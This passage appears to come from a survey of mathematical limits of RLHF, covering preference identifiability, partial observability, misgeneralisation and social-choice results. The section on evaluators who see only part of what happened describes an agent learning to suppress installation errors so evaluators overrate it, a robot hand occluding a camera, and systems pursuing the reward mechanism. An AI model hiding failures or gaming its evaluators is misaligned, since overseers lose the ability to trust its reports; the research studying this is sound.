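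The proof does not establish how large an input must be before the network fails. It covers inputs of unlimited length, but real models accept a limited number of tokens, and a network with many layers may handle every program its users give it. The proof also does not establish how often errors occur, because a model that is wrong on one program in a billion still fails to compute the function. To find out whether the limit matters, a developer would have to measure error rates on programs of realistic size, including ones that the policy has an incentive to make confusing.

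A developer can easily avoid this limit by having the reward model write out its reasoning before it gives a score, which is still RLHF as Casper and colleagues define it. The limit therefore holds for one-pass scoring, but RLHF can overcome it if training teaches the model to reason its way to the right score. A preference cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, is harder to deal with because no single score can represent it, whatever model computes the score and however long it reasons first.

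## Proofs about what human feedback can reveal

Even a reward model that could represent someone's preferences exactly would have to learn them from what that person does. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Weighing two parcels together a thousand times gives a precise total but not the weight of each, while also weighing one of them alone would give both. Similarly, preferences can't be identified from feedback when two different sets of them would produce identical feedback.

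Sometimes this does no harm, just as someone who pays postage on both parcels together needs only the total. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a general test. Write $f(R)$ for the feedback that a person with reward function $R$ would give, and $g(R)$ for what the developer wants to work out from it, such as the best policy. Unlimited feedback is good enough exactly when, for every pair of reward functions,

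$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \implies g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

To prove that some kind of feedback is insufficient, one only needs to find two reward functions that produce the same feedback but require different policies.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

Suppose a judge always picks the shorter of two answers. She may like short answers, she may like long answers but reliably choose the wrong one, or she may not care and pick the shorter one out of habit.

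Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe each explanation of a judge's behaviour as a reward function $R$ paired with a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the judge in more situations does not help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her does not help either, because her reply is also behaviour.

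The Bradley–Terry model has the same gap. Add a number $b$ for how reliably the judge picks the response with the higher score:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(b\,[r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\big).$$

Replacing $b$ with $-b$ and every score $r$ with $-r$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In RLHF, developers rule out the reversed scores only by assuming that $b$ is positive. If an AI system made no assumption of this kind, then whatever policy it followed, some reward function compatible with the behaviour would make its loss at least half of the worst possible.

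Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this preference fails in two ways. First, turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long. Second, a very short program can explain people as wanting exactly what they do, by giving reward 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. It is only a line or two longer than the shortest description of the behaviour, and no explanation that generates the behaviour can be much shorter than that description. A realistic account must be longer because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number sways what they will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

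Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the claim about realistic accounts but do not prove it. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. The argument from minus signs is more robust because it requires only a language in which negation adds little to a program's length. In such a language, simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a preference from its opposite.

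Escaping this result requires an assumption about human error that does not come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and point out that people must share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and what mistakes others make. In their example, a poker player named Alice calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and think, based on her cards, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he will win. Seeing how she reached her decision could show which explanation is right, but only to an observer who knew what each part of her reasoning represented.

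It is reasonable to assume that $b$ is positive, because it is implausible that human evaluators prefer bad answers and keep picking good ones by mistake. The result matters more for systematic errors. If evaluators favour confident answers, they may value confidence or mistake it for accuracy. Both explanations fit the same comparisons, but a different chatbot would be right in each case. A wrong assumption about error can also make evaluators seem irrational when they are not. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between options she finds incomparable will look irrational, since she may choose differently on different days. Letting evaluators decline to choose would remove this cause of apparent irrationality.

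### What each kind of feedback leaves open

If one grants an assumption about how people err, the remaining ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues worked out what it consists of for many kinds of feedback, in a setting where an agent moves step by step between a finite number of states. One change that most feedback cannot detect is potential shaping. It adds a bonus $\Phi$ for arriving in a state and takes the bonus back on leaving:

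$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode the bonuses cancel, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

| Feedback, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
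|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Demonstrations by an expert who errs less when more is at stake | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible results | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with Bradley–Terry errors | Potential shaping | Yes |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, without errors | Potential shaping, the scale of the rewards, and possibly more | Not always, if outcomes depend on chance |
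| Choices between gambles on episodes | Potential shaping and the scale of the rewards | Yes |

Comparisons between two options are more informative when judges sometimes make mistakes than when they never do, provided that mistakes are more common when the options are close in value. The error rate then shows how large the gap in value is, whereas error-free comparisons show only which option is better.

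The answers in the last column assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose a courier takes a shortcut that leads half the time to a park and half the time to a market. We can learn from her choices that the shortcut is worth 5 on average, but not whether the park is worth 10 and the market 0, or the other way round. If the shortcut later leads to the park nine times in ten, it is worth 9 if the park is worth 10, but only 1 if the market is. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever a new environment behaves differently from the old one, demonstrations put essentially no limit on the average reward of an action. Their proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, which is natural for the courier but not for every task.

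Combining two kinds of feedback always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other does not. In a fixed environment, most kinds leave similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues expect watching people in several environments to reveal more.

### Comparisons without magnitudes

In the coding assistant example, the plain fix (A) always looked worth 1, while the deeper repair (B) looked worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, so A won 60% of the comparisons despite B's higher average of 4. Now suppose B looked worth only 2 in those 40% of cases. A would still win 60% of the comparisons, but B's average would fall to 0.8. Both situations produce the same data, even though B is the better choice in the first and A is the better choice in the second.

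The example works only if evaluators nearly always pick whatever looks better to them, choosing B less than one time in six when it looks worthless. If they made random errors of the standard Bradley–Terry kind, they would choose B more often in that situation, and it would win 56% of the comparisons in the original case and 45% in the altered one. Comparisons would then give the right order in both cases, but they would still get the size of the gap wrong. A 56% win rate translates into a score difference of about 0.25, while the difference in average perceived worth is 3.

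Using errors to measure the strength of preferences also requires knowing how errors depend on the answers' values. If one answer beats another two times out of three, their values differ by 0.69 under the usual model. Under another version of the model, one value is twice the other, which could mean 0.2 against 0.1 or 20 against 10. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* proves that under this version, comparisons can still lead to very poor policies. Developers rarely have the data to check which version is right, because most datasets contain only one comparison of each pair of answers.

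Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a short general proof that ranking answers to the same prompt can fail to reveal which model a developer prefers. In their example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has better style on a second prompt. One developer might care more about the medical error and another more about style, yet both would rank the answers to each prompt the same way. Any training algorithm that uses only these rankings must then give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. The proof covers both RLHF and DPO.

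*The Limits of Preference Data* treats a pretrained model as a set of strategies, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which query. It proves that for every pretrained model and every training algorithm, there is some goal for which even unlimited, error-free comparisons yield a policy worse than the best available one. The policy falls short by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and human goals need not resemble it. The proof also assumes that the model cannot recognise the ideal strategy for each query individually.

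Pairwise comparisons typically undervalue a strategy that is rarely the best but never bad. Suppose a direct way of solving problems scores 1, 1 and 0 on three tasks, while a cautious way, which rechecks its steps, scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The direct way wins two of the three comparisons, but the cautious way has the higher total, 2.3 against 2. To test for this effect, the researchers took 50 reasoning questions and, for each, paired a correct answer that rechecked its steps with a correct answer that did not. The language model Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human evaluator, preferred the answer without rechecking in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers in each pair were correct, the experiment captured the disadvantage of caution but none of its benefit. It shows that evaluators may well penalise rechecking, but not that training on their preferences would make a model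 worse overall.

Collecting a little information about magnitudes can avoid this limitation. *The Limits of Preference Data* cites a method that keeps the shortfall within a constant factor using a number of ratings proportional to the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Whitfill and Slocum instead collected more than 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay to replace one answer with another. Their labellers estimated that this took 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. This small increase in time avoids what Casper and colleagues list as a fundamental trade-off between rich and efficient feedback.

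To test it, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say directly which model they preferred. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. In a more realistic test with a full language model, the two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% against 51.1%). When the researchers weighted the answers by what people would pay for them, training on payments scored 56.7% against 52.8%, though it did worse on differences of style. Richer feedback helped in the way the theory predicts, by shifting effort to the cases people care about most, but the gains were modest and the payments were hypothetical.

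### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Feedback can also mislead when people judge correctly from what they see but do not see everything. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the example of an AI agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. With some illustrative values, and an evaluator who thinks these two explanations equally likely, the outcomes look like this:

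| What happened | What the log shows | True worth | How it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success message | 5 | 5 |
| Installation failed openly | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed and the agent hid it | Nothing | −6 | −3 |
| Agent did not try | Nothing | 0 | −3 |

Suppose half of all attempts succeed. An open attempt is worth 0 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth −0.5 on average but appears to be worth 1, so training teaches the agent to hide its errors. A more suspicious evaluator, who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure, removes that incentive but creates a different problem when only one attempt in ten succeeds. The best course is then not to try, but doing nothing appears to be worth −5.4, so the agent learns to make open attempts, which are worth −4 on average.

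In the first failure, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the truly best one because evaluators overestimate it more. In the second, overjustification, the policy gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, a policy that looks best to the evaluators but isn't must show at least one of these failures. The proof holds even with unlimited comparisons and evaluators whose only errors are Bradley–Terry noise, and it also applies to DPO.

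Casper and colleagues nevertheless call partial observability tractable, because developers can show evaluators everything that the policy observes. This works when a specific piece of information is missing. In one experiment they describe, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it. A second camera angle would probably have revealed this. But Casper and colleagues also concede that limited time and attention can have the same effect as missing information. Nobody reads a log of many thousands of lines in full, so it is doubtful that the problem stays tractable as tasks get longer, even if evaluators can judge what they do read.

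Another possible escape is to model what evaluators believe when they see a given log. If a developer knew those beliefs exactly, comparisons would reveal the average worth that evaluators attach to each observation:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s),$$

where $G(s)$ is the true worth of a course of events $s$ and $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability that evaluators give it after observing $o$. Any change to $G$ that leaves all these averages the same remains invisible. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so comparisons cannot show that the evaluator would mind the suppression.

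Lang and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated evaluator with known beliefs. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four settings, while the corrected version found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that setting. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors about the reward. The method would be much harder to apply to real people, who don't hold definite beliefs about every state of a complex computer system. Giving evaluators more information, or letting them question the policy about what it did, looks more practical.

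### Fitting every training case and still generalising wrongly

All the failures so far persist with unlimited data, but another arises because real datasets are finite. Suppose every correct answer in a training set also happens to sound confident. A reward model that scores confidence then fits the data as well as one that scores correctness. Casper and colleagues mention this correlation as one that a reward model could learn from the pretrained model's outputs. In this example, the evaluators have made no mistakes and can see everything they need. If they compared a hesitant correct answer with a confident wrong one, they would choose the correct one.

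A policy can go wrong in the same way even when every reward it received in training was correct. Casper and colleagues cite two 2022 papers, one by Rohin Shah and colleagues and one by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, on policies that competently pursue a wrong goal because it was correlated with the right one during training. Shah and colleagues describe a scenario in which a system trained with RLHF pursues the mechanism that hands out rewards instead of its intended task.

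Casper and colleagues call both versions of the problem fundamental, though only marginally so. One of their reasons, for which they cite Skalse and colleagues, is that several reward functions can fit even infinite data. But most of the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues found does not affect which policy is best in a fixed environment. The stronger argument is that deployment always differs from training, so a correlation that held throughout training may break down.

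Questions chosen to distinguish between rival explanations can resolve the ambiguity with much less data than collecting more of the same kind. If one pair of answers in a thousand separates confidence from correctness, a random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no such pair. A developer who already suspects that the reward model confuses the two can write such a pair directly, but it is hard to know what to suspect. Casper and colleagues report that it helps to collect diverse or adversarial examples, and examples about which the reward model is uncertain, but they add that neural networks' estimates of their own uncertainty can be unreliable. A reward model that has confused confidence with correctness may therefore estimate its uncertainty as low even when it is wrong.

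### Not learnable, or only in need of more samples

Learning theory offers a way to tell when more samples would eventually be enough. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) consider rewards that are either 1 (acceptable) or 0 (not). A fixed model produces several candidate responses to each prompt, and every candidate has at least a chance $\gamma$ of being acceptable. The learner sees prompts with every candidate marked as acceptable or not, and must then choose an acceptable candidate for new prompts. Drawing $\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ candidates is enough to include an acceptable one with probability $1-\varepsilon$. If one response in ten is acceptable, 47 candidates give a 99% chance.

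Whether the learner can pick the right candidate depends on which reward functions it has to consider. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension as the largest number of response pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable response, for which every combination of acceptable responses is possible. They prove that the learner can succeed with a finite number of samples if and only if this dimension is finite.

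If people accept every answer below some unknown length, the dimension is 0. A longer answer is never acceptable when a shorter one is not, so the learner can pick the shortest candidate without any data. If people might accept either every answer below some length or every answer above it, the dimension is 1, because the learner has to find out whether people prefer shorter or longer answers. If acceptability could follow a separate, unrelated rule for each of infinitely many prompts, the dimension is infinite, and no finite dataset can determine what to do with a new prompt.

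This means that whenever the dimension is finite, enough examples can overcome misgeneralisation on familiar kinds of prompts. A reward model stored on a computer has a finite number of possible settings, so its dimension is always finite, but the guarantee may be useless in practice. Hanneke and colleagues cite a related result in which the shortfall is at most of the order of $\ln|\mathcal{R}|/m$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of possible reward functions and $m$ the number of examples. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, a 1% shortfall would require roughly 8 trillion examples. Networks usually learn from far fewer, so the bound does not predict how many a developer will need.

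The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among those considered, that the marks are correct, and that new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. Hidden errors in a log violate the assumption about marks, and changed conditions in deployment violate the assumption about prompts, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply in either case, even if the dimension is finite.

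## Proofs about combining the preferences of people who disagree

Even if developers knew exactly what every person wanted, they would still have to combine those preferences, because RLHF usually trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies it to language models. Some of the results concern one way of fitting a reward model, while others would be a problem for any system that gives everyone the same answer.

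### A cycle that no score can represent

Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C to the same prompt:

| Person | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A reward model that matched all three majorities would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which no numbers satisfy.

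Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons gives all three answers the same score. The reward model therefore predicts an even split on each pair, although people divide two to one, and training doesn't change the proportions in which the starting model gives the three answers. If a slight imbalance breaks the tie, training with a weak KL penalty can produce a policy that nearly always gives one answer, even though most people would prefer a different one.

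Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no comparison ends in a tie, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. They estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six possible rankings of three answers produce a cycle. They also prove that, for any fixed number of people that is three or more, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. They conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences.

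This conclusion goes further than the proof. In the more general of their two models, each answer $i$ has a quality $\lambda_i$, and each person ranks the answers at random, with better answers tending to come earlier. A random person then prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A reward model could therefore represent the whole population's preferences exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel's majorities differ by chance from the population's. If the qualities differ, a large enough panel would remove them. The theorem shows that a few people who rank very many answers will almost certainly produce a cycle somewhere, possibly among answers that no chatbot would give. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found cyclic preferences in real data, but the proof cannot show how common they are among good answers to real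 prompts.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Does an unrestricted Bradley–Terry reward meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted preferences | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Yes |
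| A coherent result | The group ranking contains no cycles | Yes, because scores are numbers |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Yes |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two | No |
| No dictator | No one person's ranking always prevails | Yes, if several people supply comparisons |

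Preference learning therefore gives up independence, so the order of two answers can depend on which other answers people compared.

Arrow's problem doesn't always arise in preference learning. With only two answers, a majority vote meets all of Arrow's conditions. With more than two, cycles may be impossible because people's preferences share a pattern. For example, if answers differ only in length, and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length, majority votes among an odd number of people can't produce a cycle. Arrow also assumed that only rankings count, so the theorem doesn't apply to ratings that measure everyone's strength of preference on a common scale. A chatbot also doesn't need a group ranking, because it can give different answers on different occasions or to different people.

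### What a Bradley–Terry reward measures

The way fitted rewards break independence follows from a short proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out. Fix a prompt, and suppose developers draw both answers in each comparison from the same pool, collect unlimited data, and let every answer have any score. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer reduces the training loss. For each answer $y$, this means that

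$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its average chance of beating a random alternative. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

In an example adapted from Liu and colleagues, five people rank three possible chatbot replies: a brief one, an explained one, and a padded version of the explained one. Three people rank them brief, explained, padded. The other two rank them explained, padded, brief.

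| Answer | Against brief | Against explained | Against padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Explained | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The brief reply beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, but the explained reply has the higher Borda score. Bradley–Terry fitting scores the explained reply about 0.30 above the brief one, which predicts that the explained reply wins 58% of their direct comparisons, although it actually wins 40%. If the starting model gives the three replies equally often, training with a KL penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$ produces a policy that gives the explained reply about 95% of the time.

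Without the padded reply, the brief one would win. The padded reply changes the result even though nobody ranks it first, so the rule fails independence. People can also exploit the rule. If the three who prefer brevity falsely ranked the explained reply last, its average would fall to 40% and the brief reply would win with 60%.

Whether the original result is a mistake depends on the standard used to judge it. Everyone ranks the explained reply first or second, while two people in five rank the brief one last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour widely acceptable answers over those with a narrow majority, and that critics think the rule rewards blandness. A developer who wants to please people on average might well prefer the explained reply, so the fact that it loses a majority vote isn't enough to show that training has gone wrong.

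A Borda score can also be a poor guide to average benefit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% who need it and −1 to everyone else, because it wastes their time. Like the coding assistant's deeper repair, an answer that includes it has the higher average value but loses most comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the information out.

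Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as family income in this example or the standard that evaluators apply. They trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and the other half recorded which was less harmful. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into responding harmfully. The model trained on both halves preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness. However, the model trained only on harmlessness was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

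Their remedy keeps the comparisons but has the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range may mean that people are judging by different standards. When they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the rate of preferring harmful responses fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they scored responses by the same model's average, the rate was 32.1%, worse than with ordinary training, so the improvement came from caution about disputed responses. This method avoids the limitation while staying within RLHF, but a response can lose out merely because some people object to it.

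### Near-duplicate answers

A Borda score averages over the other answers, so it depends on how many versions of each answer the pool contains. Suppose people prefer B to A by 60% to 40%, B to C by 60% to 40%, and A to C by 75% to 25%. B averages 60% and A averages 57.5%. If we add a paraphrase of C that people like exactly as much as the original, A's average rises to 63.3% while B's stays at 60%. A now has the highest reward, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed.

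This matters for language models because they produce many wordings of the same answer. The number of versions in the pool depends on what the model that generated them tends to produce, and it can change the reward and therefore what people appear to want.

Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang. It weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so paraphrases together get roughly the weight that one would get alone. Adding a near-copy then barely changes any reward, provided that people's preferences vary smoothly between similar answers. The developer still has to decide what counts as similar. For example, treating two medical answers as copies would be dangerous if they differed only in the word "not".

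### Rewards from a restricted class

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have any score. A real reward model computes scores from shared parameters, so raising one score changes others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which each answer has a fixed list of numerical features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The paper tests this kind of model against unanimity (also called Pareto optimality) and pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if the majorities form a coherent ranking that the reward model could produce, it should produce that ranking.

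They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting can fail both conditions, even when everyone gives a complete ranking. The same holds for every other training loss in a broad class. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports an incorrect value in the proof, but the result holds once that value is corrected.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler example that shows the cause. With some illustrative numbers, it has three answers with two features each:

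| Answer | Features | Worth to a person with weights 0.1 and 1 | Reward if all the weight is on the first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The person prefers C to B. Suppose that the squares of the reward's two weights must sum to 1. The best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because this separates A from the other two by the widest margin. It therefore ranks B above C, contrary to the preference of the only person who gave feedback. With several people, the weights need no explicit limit. Where people disagree, a large difference in scores worsens the fit because it contradicts somebody's preference, so the disagreement keeps the weights small.

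A more flexible reward model does not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights. But the counterexamples grow with the model, and for a polynomial of degree $d$ they use $d(d+1)+2$ answers, or 112 for degree 10. As with the perceptron, the proof fixes the model first and then constructs a problem too large for it, so it does not establish that a modern reward model fails on ordinary data.

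Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as in Constitutional AI. A reward model that violates unanimity could then rate one response above another that is better by every one of its principles. Unanimity may seem less important when the voters are a large group of people, since they rarely all agree on anything.

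Several changes restore the lost conditions, each at a price:

- Ge and colleagues propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each place it chooses the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes, among those that a linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. It meets both conditions, but it assumes that a linear reward could reproduce each person's own ranking, and it replaces ordinary training with a series of optimisation problems.
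- Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training and change the data. Linear rewards respect unanimity if comparisons point equally in every direction of the feature space and are equally long, along with some further assumptions. Majority consistency can still fail, and few developers could collect data so evenly.
- Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy both conditions. Where majorities form a cycle, they discard enough of them to break it. The corrections are useless for new answers, so a second version of the method finds weights that work reasonably well without them. On a dataset that recorded each evaluator's choices, those weights committed 16% fewer violations than Bradley–Terry fitting.

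The conditions can be met on a fixed list of answers but, as the last figure shows, a reward that has to score new answers still violates many of them.

### How much average benefit training can lose

When a method fails a condition, people may lose a great deal or almost nothing. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) therefore measure the loss directly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and makes Bradley–Terry errors, with a reliability $b$ like the one in the previous section. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value that any allowed policy could achieve to the average value of the policy that the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that people may get as little as half the average value they could have had.

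With one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}$$

when there are many possible answers. If people choose a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $b$ is about 4.6 and the formula gives 2.34.

The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. Suppose 1% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 99% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.0043. With $b = 4.6$, people split 50–50 on every pair of answers, because a strong preference affects choices less, relative to its strength, than a weak one. The special answer is worth 0.01 on average and each of the others only 0.0043, but no method can tell from the comparisons which answer is special.

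RLHF can do worse than this minimum. The comparison looks like this, where "limited movement" means that the policy must stay within a set distance of the starting model:

| Method | Distortion with unlimited movement | Distortion with limited movement |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $b$ when $b$ is large, and at most of order $b^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $b$, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
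| Nash learning | Equal to the minimum | Equal to the minimum |

For $b = 4.6$, the upper bound for RLHF with unlimited movement is about 5.5. Limiting movement makes the result worse because the reward model may have been trained mostly on comparisons involving answers that the policy can't give. Suppose 96% of people value answers A, B and C at 0.22, 0 and 1, and the other 4% value them at 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never gives C, and training can't move the policy far enough to change that, the policy will choose B. The average value of B is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for A.

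The example depends on a mismatch between the answers that people compare and the answers that the starting model gives. Developers can reduce the mismatch by having people compare answers sampled from that model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when there is no mismatch, so their most alarming results may not apply to developers who work this way.

### Nash learning from human feedback

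Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced, doesn't give each answer a score. A model instead predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Training then treats the choice of policy as a game between two players, each of whom wants people to prefer its answers to the other's:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other policy. In the cycle among three people, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. In practice, developers train the policy against versions of itself and add a KL penalty for both players.

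This removes the obstacle that cycles create for reward models, and it achieves the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per person. The guarantee holds however developers choose the pairs and however far they let the policy move. The proof uses the fact that the policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the one with the highest average value. A bound on how far win rates can depart from average values then limits how far the policy's average value can fall below that rival's.

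Nash learning doesn't protect minorities as reliably as Liu and colleagues suggest. They prove that its policy mixes several answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others by majority vote, and that an answer that does is unlikely to exist when there are many answers. The second result uses the same model of random rankings as their result on cycles, so it also depends on a fixed panel. When such an answer exists, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives it. In the five-person example, everyone gets the brief reply, which two of them like least, while RLHF chooses the reply that everyone ranks first or second.

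The method has other drawbacks. The preference model has to compare pairs of answers, and training has to find an equilibrium between two changing policies instead of optimising for a fixed target. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change the unpenalised solution, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can.

### Strength of preference, linked answers and separate models

The minimum distortion assumes that each person makes a single comparison. Such data cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly split between people who strongly prefer one and people who strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person, or a choice of the best of three answers, can reveal the full mix of preferences if people's values have a suitably simple structure. Developers would have to record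 which comparisons came from the same person, which takes little effort, and assume that values have this structure, which may be false. The alignment method would also have to use the record of who made each comparison, because the minimum still applies to Nash learning and RLHF however many comparisons each person makes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people record how strongly they feel as numerical values, ordinary regression recovers each answer's average value despite hidden context, which comparisons cannot always do. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected are one way to obtain such values, and collecting them took little extra time. But adding up different people's numbers assumes that the same number means the same thing for everyone. A payment of $10 is a smaller sacrifice for a rich person than for a poor one, so payments give the rich more influence. People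 who know how developers will use their ratings can also exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

Developers can also use different rewards for different people instead of seeking one that suits everyone. Some methods group evaluators by background or past choices and fit a reward model to each group. Others learn a small set of shared reward components and estimate each user's mix of them from a few comparisons. A user who likes brief replies can then get them without imposing them on anyone else. These methods require data about each user or group, and Halpern and colleagues note the risk of narrowing the information people see and confirming their existing views.

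### Whether RLHF is at fault

Ge and colleagues conclude that current RLHF practice is flawed by the standards of social choice theory, and Liu and colleagues recommend modelling preferences directly instead of using rewards. Casper and colleagues take the opposing view that any method that must give one answer to people who disagree will leave some of them dissatisfied.

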